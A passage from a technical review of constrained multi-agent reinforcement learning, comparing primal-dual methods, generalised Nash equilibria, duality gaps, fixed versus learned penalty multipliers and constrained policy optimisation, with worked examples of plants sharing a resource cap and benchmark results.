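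The allowances change much more slowly than the policies. Increasing one device's allowance lowers that device's cost in proportion to its multiplier and raises the other devices' costs through congestion. At the best allowances, these two effects normally balance, so each device's multiplier reflects the harm its use causes the others. A common price is meant to produce the same balance, but allowances reach it by changing quantities. Estimating the effects takes three policy evaluations per device, however many devices there are.

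In small simulated systems, with 15 runs per experiment, this method beat independent learning at every size tested. Independent learners overloaded the server so badly that, in larger systems, they would have done better by never using it. A method with a central critic eventually performed about as well with ten devices, but needed about six times as much training.

Between updates, a device cannot use another's unused allowance. The allowances also limit how often devices use the server but not how many use it at once, so they don't enforce a hard capacity. Fox and colleagues leave open how devices would exchange the information needed for the updates, but suggest broadcasts from the server or consensus between devices.

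### Feasible policies and stationary points

Many of the proofs guarantee only a stationary point, where no small change in the policies raises the Lagrangian and no permitted change in the price lowers it. Such a point can be far from the best policy. For example, the two plants that earn only when both run are at a stationary point when both are idle and the price is zero, where they meet the limit but earn nothing.

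The methods' guarantees differ in what they imply for the limit and for reward:

| Method | Limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Kahe and Kebriaei | Met on average if the final price is strictly inside its allowed range | Near a local optimum at the final price, with accurate critics |
| Amaya-Corredor and colleagues | Met up to errors in the policies and prices | Near the best only if the policies and the average price are accurate |
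| Dai and colleagues | Nearly met if the prices stay below their maximum | Approximate stationary point |
| Coordination graphs | No strict guarantee for the policy the agents actually use | Near a stationary point with neural networks |
| Fox and colleagues | Each device learns to respect its allowance, but the server has no hard cap | Local optimum for the approximate congestion |

Kahe and Kebriaei come closest to guaranteeing a feasible policy, but their proof has a flaw. It describes a final state in which every agent's own cost equals the limit, which is impossible in their market test because one firm's cost is always zero. Their conclusion about the average cost can still hold. Doubly stochastic averaging does not change the mean price, so inside its allowed range the mean can stop moving only when the average excess over the limit is zero.

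In the method of Dai and colleagues, a stationary point can violate a limit only if that limit's price has reached its maximum. Otherwise, raising the price would lower the Lagrangian. At an approximate stationary point with error ε, a limit whose price is at least 1 below the maximum can be violated by at most N√ε, where N is the number of agents. With ten agents and ε = 0.0001, this is 0.1. More training cannot remove the part of ε that comes from ignoring distant agents.

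Kahe and Kebriaei assume that the agents' behaviour changes continuously with the price, as do Amaya-Corredor and colleagues. The plant that always runs when the price is below 1 and never runs when it is above 1 violates this assumption. If identical plants disagree even slightly about a price near 1, some can run at full capacity while others stay idle. Teams whose members randomise independently can also have a duality gap, which better communication about the price does not close.

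## Self-interested agents under a shared limit

Ships that share an emission cap may belong to different companies, each interested only in its own profit. The agents then have no common reward to maximise. The usual model is a constrained Markov game, in which each agent i has its own expected discounted reward Jᵢ(π), while the shared cost C(π) depends on all agents' policies and must not exceed d.

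In an ordinary equilibrium, each agent can consider any policy. Under a shared limit, the policies open to one agent depend on what the others do, so the solution is a generalised Nash equilibrium. *Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* (2026) defines this as a joint policy within the limits from which no agent can gain by a change of its own that also stays within them. In symbols, C(π*) ≤ d, and for every agent i

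Jᵢ(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) ≤ Jᵢ(π*) for every πᵢ with C(πᵢ, π*₋ᵢ) ≤ d,

where π*₋ᵢ stands for the other agents' policies.

### Two plants dividing one unit

Suppose plant A earns 2 per unit of a resource and plant B earns 1. Each plant can use up to 1 unit, but their combined use may not exceed 1 unit. If they use the whole unit, neither can take more without breaking the limit, and taking less would reduce its earnings. Every division of the whole unit is therefore a generalised equilibrium. A division that leaves part of the unit unused is not, because either plant could earn more by taking the rest.

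| Use by A and B | Earnings of A and B | Total | Price that keeps A there | Price that keeps B there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 2 | At most 2 | At least 1 |
| 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0.5 | 1.5 | Exactly 2 | Exactly 1 |
| 1/3, 2/3 | 0.67, 0.67 | 1.33 | Exactly 2 | Exactly 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1 | At least 2 | At most 1 |

Only the division that gives everything to A is possible at a common price, and that price can be anywhere from 1 to 2. A primal-dual method that starts at a price of 0 with a step of 0.4 stops at 1.2, where B shuts down and total use is exactly 1. A step of 0.7 leads to a price of 1.4 and the same division.

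All four divisions are feasible, but only the common price gives the highest total. The result is hard to call fair, since B earns nothing. Equal use lowers the pair's total earnings by 0.5, and equal earnings lower them by 0.67. If the plants actually pay the price, a regulator can share out the revenue, but a price that exists only in a training program produces none. At a price of 1.2, returning half the revenue to each plant leaves A with 1.4 and B with 0.6, and the total is still 2.

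### One multiplier for everyone

J. B. Rosen studied equilibria of this kind in 1965 and called them normalised. More recent work uses the term "variational equilibrium" when all agents share one multiplier. According to *Game-Theoretic Control with Constrained Potential Surgery* (2026), solvers for dynamic games usually look for variational equilibria because this settles which multipliers to use and keeps the computation manageable, although it excludes other generalised equilibria. The three plants with a cap of 9 also have many equilibria. In one, each plant has a quota of 3 units, and their marginal gains are 3, 2 and 1. In the variational equilibrium, the common multiplier is 2 and the plants get 4, 3 and 2 units.

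*Inverse Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games* considers games with linear dynamics, quadratic costs and linear shared limits. It shows that when each agent's cost includes a price term with the right multipliers, the generalised equilibrium is also an ordinary equilibrium of the game without limits.

A common price depends on how the designer measures each agent's reward. If B's owner counts earnings in a currency worth a third as much, B earns 3 per unit and now gets everything under the common price, although the set of generalised equilibria does not change. Rosen's definition allows for such differences in scale by giving each agent a positive weight and dividing the common multiplier by it.

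*Learning Dynamic Games for Cooperative Iterative Tasks* (2026) uses unequal multipliers to look for fairer outcomes. For three agents, it tries 16 ways of splitting the multiplier and chooses among the resulting candidates using a version of the Nash bargaining product, which multiplies the agents' gains. For plants A and B, the product is 2a(1 − a), where a is A's share. It is largest when the plants use equal amounts, whatever currency each owner uses. However, unequal prices alone would not lead the plants to this equal split. At prices of 2 for A and 1 for B, both are indifferent to how much they use, and any other price ratio gives the whole unit to one of them.

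### Markov potential games

Finding an equilibrium is hard in general, so much of the theory covers a special class. In a Markov potential game, there is one function Φ of the joint policy that tracks every agent's incentives. Whenever one agent changes its policy from πᵢ′ to πᵢ,

Jᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) = Φ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − Φ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ).

In a cooperative team, Φ is the common reward. If each agent's reward depends only on its own behaviour, as with plants A and B, Φ is the sum of the rewards.

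The potential can also differ from the total reward. Suppose two devices can use a server, and each device using it earns 2.5 minus the number of devices on it. One device alone earns 1.5, while two earn 0.5 each, or 1 in total. But the potential Φ rises from 1.5 to 2 when the second device joins, because that device gains 0.5. Maximising the potential therefore puts both devices on the server, although they would earn more in total if only one used it.

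*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) proves that a joint policy that maximises Φ within the shared limit is a generalised equilibrium, because any change that benefited one agent without breaking the limit would also raise Φ. The paper also shows that penalising every agent by λ times the shared cost gives an unconstrained potential game with potential Φ − λ(C − d). A primal-dual method could therefore use existing algorithms for potential games, provided strong duality holds.

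### The dispute over strong duality

Alatur and colleagues give an example in which it fails. Two agents each choose action 1 or action 2. Each earns 3 if both choose 1, 4 if both choose 2, and 2 if their choices differ. The cost is 1 if both choose 2 and 0 otherwise, and the expected cost may be at most 1/2.

If the agents independently choose action 2 with probabilities x and y, their expected reward is 3 − x − y + 3xy and their expected cost is xy. The best permitted choice is x = y = 0.71, which earns 3.09. Pricing gives the bound

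D(λ) = max(3 + λ/2, 4 − λ/2),

which is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 3.5. The gap of 0.41 has the same cause as in cooperative teams, since the agents could earn 3.5 by sharing a coin toss. At a price of 1, always choosing 1 together and always choosing 2 together are equally good, but the latter costs twice the permitted amount. A method that solves only the priced problem may return either.

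Feng, Dorothy and Fu (2025) claim in *Learning Nash Equilibrium of Markov Potential Games with a Shared Constraint* that strong duality holds under a strict form of the Slater condition. This condition requires that each agent can bring the expected cost a fixed margin below the limit by changing only its own policy, whatever the other agents do.

This condition does not resolve the disagreement, because the example satisfies it. An agent that always chooses 1 brings the cost to zero whatever the other does, which leaves a margin of 1/2. The policy classes don't explain the disagreement either, since both papers require agents to randomise independently. Feng and colleagues use an infinite discounted game and the example has a single step, but repeating the example forever multiplies its rewards, cost, limit and gap by the same factor, 1/(1 − γ). Their theorem is therefore false as stated.

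The proof makes the same mistake as Khan and Subramanian's first one. It treats the set of distributions over histories that independent agents can produce as convex. Feng and colleagues adapted their argument from Chen, Ma and Zhou's *Finding Correlated Equilibrium of Constrained Markov Game* (2022), which proves a zero duality gap for correlated equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, agents have a shared signal that independent agents lack. A mediator draws a joint action and tells each agent its own part, and no agent gains by disobeying.

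The bound on violations for Feng and colleagues' learning method has a separate problem. In each round, the method finds an equilibrium at the current price and then updates the price. At the end, it picks one round's policy at random. According to the theorem, the expected violation of that policy, counting only the positive part, approaches zero if the equilibria are exact. But in the example, the method can end up alternating between the two joint actions. Half the draws then exceed the limit by 1/2, so the expected violation approaches 1/4. The proof uses a reference price that changes from round to round, which is also the flaw in Chen, Huang and Zhou's bound for cooperative teams.

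The strict Slater condition also excludes many resource problems. It can hold for collision avoidance, where either of two robots may be able to prevent a collision alone. But it fails for plants A and B, because if B uses the whole unit, A cannot bring the total below 1. Similarly, one ship can't bring a fleet under its emission cap if the other 49 burn as much fuel as they can.

### Letting agents take turns

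Alatur and colleagues propose coordinate ascent instead of a price for the whole game. The agents start from a joint policy within the limit. In each round, every agent works out its best permitted policy while the others' policies stay fixed, and the agent with the largest gain switches to its new policy. The process stops when no agent can gain more than a small amount. Each agent's problem in a round is an ordinary constrained Markov decision process, for which strong duality holds, so the agent can use a price in its own calculation.

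Each change raises Φ by more than ε/2, where ε is the permitted error. With rewards between 0 and 1, N agents and H steps per episode, Φ can rise by at most NH, so the method needs at most 2NH/ε rounds. For two agents, six steps and ε = 0.1, the limit is 240 rounds. The agents need far more samples than rounds to learn. Halving ε takes roughly 8 times as many samples if they can sample any situation in a simulator, and roughly 32 times as many if they can only run permitted policies in the real environment.

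In a test on a four-by-four grid, two agents had to reach a target while keeping the expected number of collisions at or below 0.1. Over 20 runs, they started without collisions and converged to an expected number close to the limit. Directly solving the problem with a penalty on collisions could instead return a policy under which they always collided once.

The result of coordinate ascent depends on the starting policy. If plant B starts with the whole unit, neither plant can gain without breaking the limit, so the method stops at once with a total of 1 instead of 2. In the example with two actions, it also stops at once if both agents start by always choosing 1, and they earn 3 instead of 3.09.

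Taking turns also requires coordination during training. In *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, Jordan, Barakat and He (2024) developed a policy gradient method in which each agent learns from its own actions and rewards and the shared state. According to Feng and colleagues, the method must start from a policy that respects the limit, and every policy it tries also respects it. In *Learning Nash in Constrained Markov Games with an α-Potential*, Das and Eksin relax the requirement that changes in the potential match an agent's gain exactly, allowing a difference of up to α.

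### A sequence of priced games

Das, Paternain and colleagues (2025), in *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Constrained Markov Games*, don't require a potential. They divide one endless run into epochs of equal length. At the start of each epoch, a solver finds an equilibrium of the game in which every agent i maximises

Jᵢ(π) − λ(C(π) − d),

where Jᵢ and C are now long-run averages. The agents follow these policies for one epoch, and the usual rule then updates λ from the measured cost.

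Under the strict Slater condition, the average cost over the whole run meets the limit with probability one. The sequence of policies is also an approximate equilibrium in which no agent can gain more than ηB²/2 per step, where η is the step size and B is the largest possible difference between one step's cost and the limit. In the two-action example, B is 1/2, so η = 0.1 gives a bound of 0.0125.

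This guarantee is consistent with the failure of strong duality because it covers a sequence of policies rather than one fixed policy. If the solver picks the equilibrium whose priced reward is highest, the agents in the example both choose 2 when the price is below 1 and both choose 1 when it is above 1. On average they earn 3.5 and meet the limit exactly, because the changing price coordinates them. But they exceed the limit in about half of all epochs, and Das and colleagues do not claim that the policies converge. A different solver could have both agents choose 1 at every price, which earns only 3.

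The solver is the hardest part of the method because no efficient algorithm is known for finding even approximate Nash equilibria in general games. The method is therefore practical mainly for special classes such as potential games. Its test game also provides little evidence about conflicting interests, since the two simulated hunters share all their rewards. *The Lagrangian Method for Solving Locally Constrained Markov Games* extends the approach to individual agents' limits that depend on everyone's actions, with a separate multiplier for each agent.

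### Opponents with a joint budget

*Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Wei and colleagues, 2023) studies a zero-sum game in which one player tries to minimise the reward and the other to maximise it. The players move through separate sets of states but share a budget for their expected total use.

An ordinary Lagrangian would add λ times the excess use to the reward, which penalises the minimiser for overuse but rewards the maximiser for it. Ding and colleagues therefore write a separate penalty term for each player, so that both are penalised when total use exceeds the budget. The two terms share a multiplier that rises and falls with the joint excess.

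The players don't initially know how their actions change their states, and the rewards can change arbitrarily between episodes. Over T episodes, regret and total violation both grow at most in proportion to √T, up to logarithmic factors. The proof requires only that some joint policy stay strictly within the budget, not that each player can ensure this alone.

Both measures are lenient. Low use in one episode can offset overuse in another. The regret compares each player's results against an opponent who follows the equilibrium policy, so even when regret is low, a player may still be able to exploit the policy its opponent actually used.

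### Equilibria that are safe in every state

All these guarantees concern average costs. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (Li and Azizan, 2024) instead requires a safety condition to hold in every state the agents visit. Its agents cooperate in a deterministic environment, so its equilibrium is a joint policy that no agent can safely improve alone, though two agents might be able to improve it together.

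The method searches for a controlled invariant set, a set of states from which the agents can remain safe forever, instead of using a Lagrange multiplier. A robot moving too fast towards a wall is outside this set even before it hits the wall. Each agent learns one policy for staying as safe as possible and another for the task. Inside the set, the task policy can use only actions that keep the team there. Outside it, the policy acts to reduce violations.

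Agents update one at a time while the others' policies stay fixed. For fifty ships, each with five speeds, this means comparing 250 options per state instead of 5⁵⁰. But the agents may miss a larger safe set if reaching it requires several of them to change at once.

### Ignoring the price or misreporting use

The primal-dual methods assume that agents include the price in their rewards and that the price update uses correct measurements. A designer who trains all the agents in one simulator can ensure both, but separate owners may have reason to leave out the price or report incorrect measurements. When the three plants use 4, 3 and 2 units, another unit would still be worth up to 2 to each of them. A generalised equilibrium rules out taking that unit only because doing so would break the limit, and it provides no way to stop a plant from taking it.

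The effect depends on how the plant cheats and on who measures the total. The table shows what happens when the plant with the largest demand cheats and the price settles again, with gains before any charges:

| Behaviour of the largest plant | Final price | Use by each plant | Total use | Its gain | Gain of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 4, 3, 2 | 9 | 16 | 16.5 |
| Ignores the price | 3 | 6, 2, 1 | 9 | 18 | 11.5 |
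| Reports half its use | 1.33 | 5.33, 3.67, 2.67 | 11.67 | 17.8 | 18.7 |
| Reports half, but a meter measures the total | 2.4 | 4.8, 2.6, 1.6 | 9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

If the plant ignores the price, the other two have to cut back to keep the total at 9. If the two largest plants both ignore it, they use 11 units between them, and no price can enforce the cap. False reports are harder to notice. The reported total is 9, so the price stops rising, although actual use is 30 percent above the cap. The honest plants also gain from the lower price, so they have no reason to complain. Metering total use restores the limit but still lets the cheating plant shift part of the burden to the others. Without a coordinator, a plant can do something similar by sending its neighbours a price that is too low.

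Even an honest plant can influence the price if it pays real charges and knows how the price responds. By using 3 units instead of 4, the largest plant lowers the price from 2 to 1.5 and raises its profit after charges from 8 to 9. The three plants' total gain falls from 32.5 to 31.75. This incentive is much weaker in a fleet of fifty similar ships, because one ship's use hardly changes the price.

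## Fixed reward penalties and learned multipliers compared

A designer can avoid an oscillating multiplier by fixing λ before training. The agents then maximise r − λc with a constant λ, which any standard learning algorithm can handle. If λ is chosen well, this is the same penalised reward that a primal-dual method arrives at.

### Reward shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Designers also add terms to a reward only to speed up learning. Potential-based reward shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) whenever the environment moves from state s to state s′, where Φ is a function of the state. Over an infinite run, the discounted terms cancel in pairs until only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy does not affect the starting state s₀, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy does not change. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved this in 1999. The terms also cancel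 when several agents each have their own Φ, so shaping does not change their equilibria either.

A shaping term can look like a penalty but leave the best policy unchanged. Suppose a ship's state includes its cumulative emissions E, and Φ = −wE. The ship loses γw of reward for each tonne at the step when it is emitted, then gains (1 − γ)w for that tonne at every later step. Discounted to the time of emission, these gains add up to γw and cancel the loss, so the ship's best policy emits as much as before. A penalty has to change the best policy to enforce a limit, so it cannot have this form.

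### When one fixed price is enough

A fixed penalty works better than a learned one when the designer already knows the right price, as the three plants with a cap of 9 units show. At a fixed price of 2, they use exactly 9 units in every round and gain the maximum of 32.5. A learned price that starts at 0 with a step of 0.2 leads to the same result, but only after the plants have exceeded the cap by a total of 10 units across rounds.

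However, the fixed price has to be accurate. At a price of 1.8, the plants exceed the cap by 0.6 units every round. After 17 rounds, their total overuse is larger than under the learned price, and it keeps growing.

Paternain and colleagues show that for a single agent, varying the weights and varying the limits trace the same Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which reward cannot rise without more cost. They add that no simple rule connects a weight to the cost it produces, and that finding the right weight can be as hard as solving the learning problem. Even with the right weight, policies that meet the limit and policies that break it can earn the same penalized reward, as with the single plant at a price of 1.

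In other problems, no fixed penalty weight gives the best solution within the limit. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the example of minimising cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε. For ε = 0.5, the best choice is x = 0.52, with a loss of 0.87. Adding a fixed penalty of c sin x gives x = π/2 for every c below 1, where sin x is twice the limit. For every c above 1 it gives x = 0, which meets the limit but has a loss of 1. A multiplier updated by proportional-integral control found the best x at all eight limits they tried, although the ordinary multiplier update does not converge on this problem.

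An agent that can randomise avoids this difficulty. If it chooses 0 and π/2 with equal probability, it meets the limit of 0.5 on average with an expected loss of only 0.5. Both choices are optimal at c = 1, so the only remaining problem is that the agent has no reason to prefer this mix over any other. But a team whose members randomise independently, like the two plants that earn only together, cannot always mix its joint choices this way.

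### Charging only for use above the limit

A designer can also penalize only the total use above the cap, at M per unit. For the three plants, any M of at least 2 makes 9 units the best total, because every unit beyond 9 adds less than 2 to their gain. With this exact penalty, the designer needs only a lower bound on M, not its precise value. Ramirez and colleagues exclude such penalties from their criticism because the penalties apply to violations and not to the cost itself.

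*Safe Value Functions* (2021) proves a similar result for controllers that must stay out of failure states forever. If this is possible from the starting state, any large enough penalty for failure makes every optimal controller both safe and as good as the best safe one. The required penalty depends partly on discounting. If an action gains g now but makes a failure unavoidable k steps later, a penalty M deters it only if M exceeds g/γᵏ, which is about 2.7g for γ = 0.99 and k = 100. If every useful policy has some chance of failure, as with households that draw power independently, a finite penalty makes failures rarer but may not rule them out.

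Exact penalties can also help teams with a duality gap. Suppose the two plants that earn only when both operate pay M times the amount by which their expected use exceeds 1 unit. Once M is at least 1.5, their best independent policy is for each to operate half the time, which is also the best independent policy within the limit. The penalty must apply to average use over many runs. If it applies to the excess in each run instead, the plants pay M whenever both operate, and for M above 2 they do best to stay idle.

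A large M can also keep a team at a poor division of the resource. Suppose each of the three plants uses 3 units, M is 10, and every plant maximises the total gain minus the penalty. The first plant would gain 2.5 from a fourth unit, but using it would add a penalty of 10. The third plant would lose 1.5 by giving up a unit, and nothing would offset that loss until the first plant took the unit. No plant can improve the result alone, so they can stay at a total gain of 31.5. A multiplier of 2 on every unit used moves them to 4, 3 and 2 units, because it makes the third plant cut back and lets the first expand.

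### Finding the right weight

The right price also changes with the problem. If the three plants respond fully to a fixed price of 2, the results are:

| Change | Cap | Use at a price of 2 | Right price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Each plant's first unit becomes worth 1 more | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| Each plant's first unit becomes worth 1 less | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| A fourth plant with b = 5 joins | 9 | 12 | 2.75 |
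| The number of plants and the cap both double | 18 | 18 | 2 |

A learned multiplier reaches its new value only if training continues. Once the designer stops training and deploys the policies, they are as fixed as policies trained with a constant penalty, unless they take the multiplier's current value as an input. The advantage of a learned multiplier is that the designer can retrain the policies without searching again for the penalty weight.

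Ramirez and colleagues give an example of that search for a neural network in which at least half of the weights had to be zero. Finding a suitable penalty took seven full training runs, two to bracket the answer and five to narrow it down. A constrained method can reach the target in one run. With several limits, the search is harder because the penalty weights interact.

In another test, a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70 percent. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalty weights spanning six orders of magnitude, then used the same 20 values as step sizes for a learned multiplier. No penalty weight came within one percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest gave at most 54 percent, and the six largest gave at least 75 percent. With a learned multiplier, 15 of the 20 step sizes hit the target, and the other five were too small to reach it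 in the time available. The learned multiplier gave 84 percent accuracy at the target, compared with 74 percent for the penalty weight that came closest.

They acknowledge that a finer search between weights of 1 and 2.15 might well have found a good one. The test therefore shows that the useful range of weights is narrow, but not that every fixed weight fails. The learned multiplier added about 5 percent to the time of each run in this test and under 2 percent in the test with zero weights.

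Their third objection is about accountability. Anyone can check a public cap of 9 units, but lowering a penalty weight from 2 to 1.8 looks like routine tuning, even though it raises the plants' use to 9.6 units.

### Settings that a learned multiplier needs

Learned multipliers also need tuning. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, warns that designers often have to set the initial multiplier and its learning rate by hand, and that results are sensitive to both. Setting them too high can reduce reward, and setting them too low can lead to violations. However, *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) argues that adaptive updates avoid the sensitivity to the initial multiplier in MAPPO-Lagrangian, a multi-agent method.

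Both views can be right, depending on the step size and the length of training. If the price for the three plants starts at 10 and the step size is 0.2, the price is within 0.1 of its final value by round 8. If the step size is 0.02 instead, all three plants stay shut down for the first 23 rounds.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed the multiplier network described earlier, write that damping the multiplier update with PID control adds settings and often fails to beat the ordinary update. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between the two, even after considerable tuning.

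Ramirez and colleagues reply that a poor step size only makes the solution to the right problem worse, whereas a poor penalty weight changes the problem being solved. This difference matters less if the designer deploys the last policy of an oscillating run, because that policy may be far from the limit.

### Constrained policy steps

Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Joshua Achiam and colleagues introduced in 2017, calculates a new multiplier for every policy update. It looks for the small change in the policy that adds the most reward while keeping the predicted cost within the limit. Let Δ be the change in the policy's weights, g the gradient of reward, b the gradient of cost and e the current excess over the limit. In the form that *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses for each agent in a team, the update solves

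maximise gᵀΔ subject to e + bᵀΔ ≤ 0 and ½ ΔᵀHΔ ≤ δ.

The first condition uses the current gradient to approximate the new cost linearly. The second keeps the new policy close to the old one, where linear approximations are reliable. The matrix H measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the action probabilities, and δ limits how much those probabilities may change.

For example, take a policy with two weights. Let g be (2, 1) and b be (1, 0), so that raising the first weight adds the most reward but also adds cost. If H is the identity matrix and δ is 0.02, a step can be at most 0.2 long. The solution depends on the current excess:

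| Current excess | Change in the two weights | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.18, 0.09 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.10, 0.17 | 1.42 |
| 0 | 0, 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.1 | −0.10, 0.17 | 2.58 |
| 0.3 | −0.20, 0 | None (recovery step) |

At an excess of 0.3, no permitted step can bring the cost back to the limit, so the method takes a recovery step that only reduces cost. In the other rows, the multiplier depends on the current excess and gradients rather than a running total of past violations, so it lacks the lag that makes an ordinary multiplier overshoot.

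When several agents update their policies separately, their combined changes can violate a shared limit. If the three plants use 8 units in total and each takes the one remaining unit, they will use 11. Multi-agent constrained policy optimisation (MACPO) therefore updates the agents one after another. *SafeDiSTL* explains that each agent accounts for the policies that earlier agents have already adopted in the same round. If the first plant took the last unit, the second plant's update would account for the fact that no capacity was left.

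*Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021) introduced MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. Both methods limit the size of each agent's policy updates, but MAPPO-Lagrangian replaces MACPO's constraint on cost with learned multipliers. MAPPO-Lagrangian is easier to implement and, according to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, takes less computation on most difficult tasks. The review adds that MACPO in theory improves reward and meets the limits at every iteration, whereas MAPPO-Lagrangian gives no hard guarantee.

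MACPO's guarantee is weaker in practice than this suggests. It covers only expected cost. *SafeDiSTL* adds that sampling errors, local approximations and the limited search for a good step size can violate the theory's assumptions.

For CPO, Achiam and colleagues bound the excess over the limit after one update by

√(2δ) γε/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choices change expected cost relative to the old policy. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the bound is 140. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound guarantees nothing.

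Benchmark results are also mixed. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* reports that both of its methods consistently met their limits on simulated robots and earned rewards comparable to those of strong baselines. Those baselines had no cost term, so the tests do not show how a fixed penalty would have performed. In *GUARD* (2023), a single-agent benchmark, methods with learned multipliers were the safest group overall but struggled to earn reward with robot arms. CPO-type methods kept more of the reward but were less safe, particularly in high-dimensional tasks.

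*Saute RL* compared average safety costs during training in a task where a simulated car must reach goals. The average was 19.9 for an agent with no limit, 16.8 under CPO, 16.7 with an ordinary learned multiplier and 13.7 with a PID-controlled multiplier. The paper's own method averaged 0.2, with similar task performance. It combines state augmentation, which tells the agent how much of its safety budget remains, with a fixed penalty that replaces the reward once the budget is gone. A learned multiplier that limits CVaR averaged 1.0, but the highest-cost 1 percent of its episodes each had a cost of at least 39.

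### Fixed and learned multipliers on the same tasks

The most direct comparison comes from Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They began with four navigation tasks, training agents on each with 25 fixed multipliers and ten random seeds per multiplier. For each task, they then picked the fixed multiplier at which average cost crossed the limit. The ordinary learned multiplier matched its result in two tasks and beat it in the other two.

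Spoor and colleagues attribute the learned multiplier's advantage to how training progresses. Their multiplier started at 0.001, so the agent could probably learn the task first and reduce its cost later. A fixed multiplier penalises cost from the start, before the agent has learned much about earning reward.

A revised version of the study from 2026 covers eight tasks and finds no consistent winner. In four of the tasks, a simulated body must run as fast as possible without breaking a speed limit too often. With a cost limit of 25, the average return and cost at the end of training were:

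| Task | Fixed multiplier | Ordinary update | PID control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,292 return, 6.3 cost | 1,683 return, 24.5 cost | 1,444 return, 26.6 cost |
| Walker | 2,669 return, 3.0 cost | 3,128 return, 22.6 cost | 3,132 return, 29.8 cost |
| Half-cheetah | 2,862 return, 4.8 cost | 2,746 return, 22.3 cost | 2,965 return, 16.8 cost |
| Ant | −2,602 return, 0.5 cost | 3,387 return, 27.8 cost | 3,332 return, 18.6 cost |

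The fixed multipliers had the lowest cost in every task, while each learned method's average cost exceeded the limit in at least one. The fixed multipliers usually kept cost far below the limit, which reduced reward. In the half-cheetah task, however, the fixed multiplier produced more reward than the ordinary update at about a fifth of the cost. Its results in the ant task varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 6,697.

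At a second, much looser limit, the fixed multipliers had the highest average return in all four tasks. They also had the highest cost in the hopper and ant tasks. In the half-cheetah task, the fixed multiplier had the lowest cost, 284, and an average return of 4,089, although its return again varied widely between seeds.

One limitation of the revised study is that its fixed multiplier was not quite a fixed penalty. Like Stooke and colleagues, the researchers rescaled the cost gradient to the size of the reward gradient at every update, so the effective penalty changed during training. If the gradients are exact and pull in opposite directions, a multiplier above 1 always favors reducing cost over raising reward, and one below 1 does the reverse, so training cannot settle at a compromise between the two. This may help explain why runs with fixed multipliers often ended so far from the limit.

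Second, the test used only one PID setting, with a proportional gain of 0.0001. With an excess of 100, the proportional term adds only 0.01 to the multiplier, so it provides very little damping. Stooke and colleagues found gains of 0.25 and 1 effective in their own tests. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about well-tuned PID control.

The search for the fixed values took most of the computation. With 25 values and ten seeds, it required 250 runs per task, or about 5,750 core-hours. Ten seeds with a learned multiplier took about 230 core-hours. A designer could search with far fewer runs, and could reuse the results to choose multipliers for other limits. But the results varied so much between seeds that a search with one run per value could easily pick the wrong multiplier.

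### Adjusting the multiplier to an unseen task

A fixed multiplier should be weakest when every new task needs a different one. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Moeini and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation. The agent is a neural network whose weights stay fixed after training, and it adapts to an unseen task from the record of its own attempts. The network also predicts the immediate cost ĉ of each action. The agent multiplies each action's probability by e^(−λĉ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. λ therefore discourages actions with high predicted cost without changing the reward.

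The adaptive version starts each new task with λ = 0 and updates it by the usual rule after every episode. Kwon and colleagues compared this with a fixed λ chosen on the training tasks, using the same trained networks and three seeds. In the grid room and the two navigation tasks, the agent could not see the goal or the hazards in advance. In the two running tasks, it was not given the speed limit.

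| Task | Return, fixed and adaptive | Cost, fixed and adaptive | Episodes over budget, fixed and adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid room | 0.831, 0.832 | 3.47, 3.45 | 19.0%, 18.0% |
| Point robot | 0.150, 0.164 | 10.17, 9.69 | 13.7%, 13.7% |
| Car | 0.484, 0.461 | 13.29, 11.80 | 18.7%, 16.4% |
| Half-cheetah | 220.8, 218.5 | 3.94, 3.59 | 18.0%, 15.8% |
| Ant | 274.4, 286.4 | 3.49, 4.08 | 17.4%, 18.4% |

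The adaptive multiplier reduced average cost in four tasks, by between 1 and 11 percent. In the ant task, the fixed multiplier was safer on every measure. Average cost was 17 percent higher with the adaptive multiplier than with the fixed one, and the average amount over budget was 2.23 rather than 1.78. The adaptive multiplier also led to a higher cost than using no multiplier, although fewer episodes went over budget.

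These differences are small, and adaptation may not be their only cause. In the point-robot task, the fixed multiplier was 1, while the adaptive multiplier's average peaked much higher. A larger fixed multiplier might have done just as well, but Kwon and colleagues did not test one that matched the adaptive version's average. In the two navigation tasks, however, raising the fixed multiplier sometimes increased the share of episodes over budget.

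The adaptive version did not save much tuning either. Kwon and colleagues used the same sweep of eight fixed values to set the adaptive multiplier's upper limit, and chose its step size in a further test in the grid room. The adaptive multiplier also always starts at zero, so it provides no protection in the first episode of a new task, whereas a fixed multiplier applies from the first action.

### Prices known in advance

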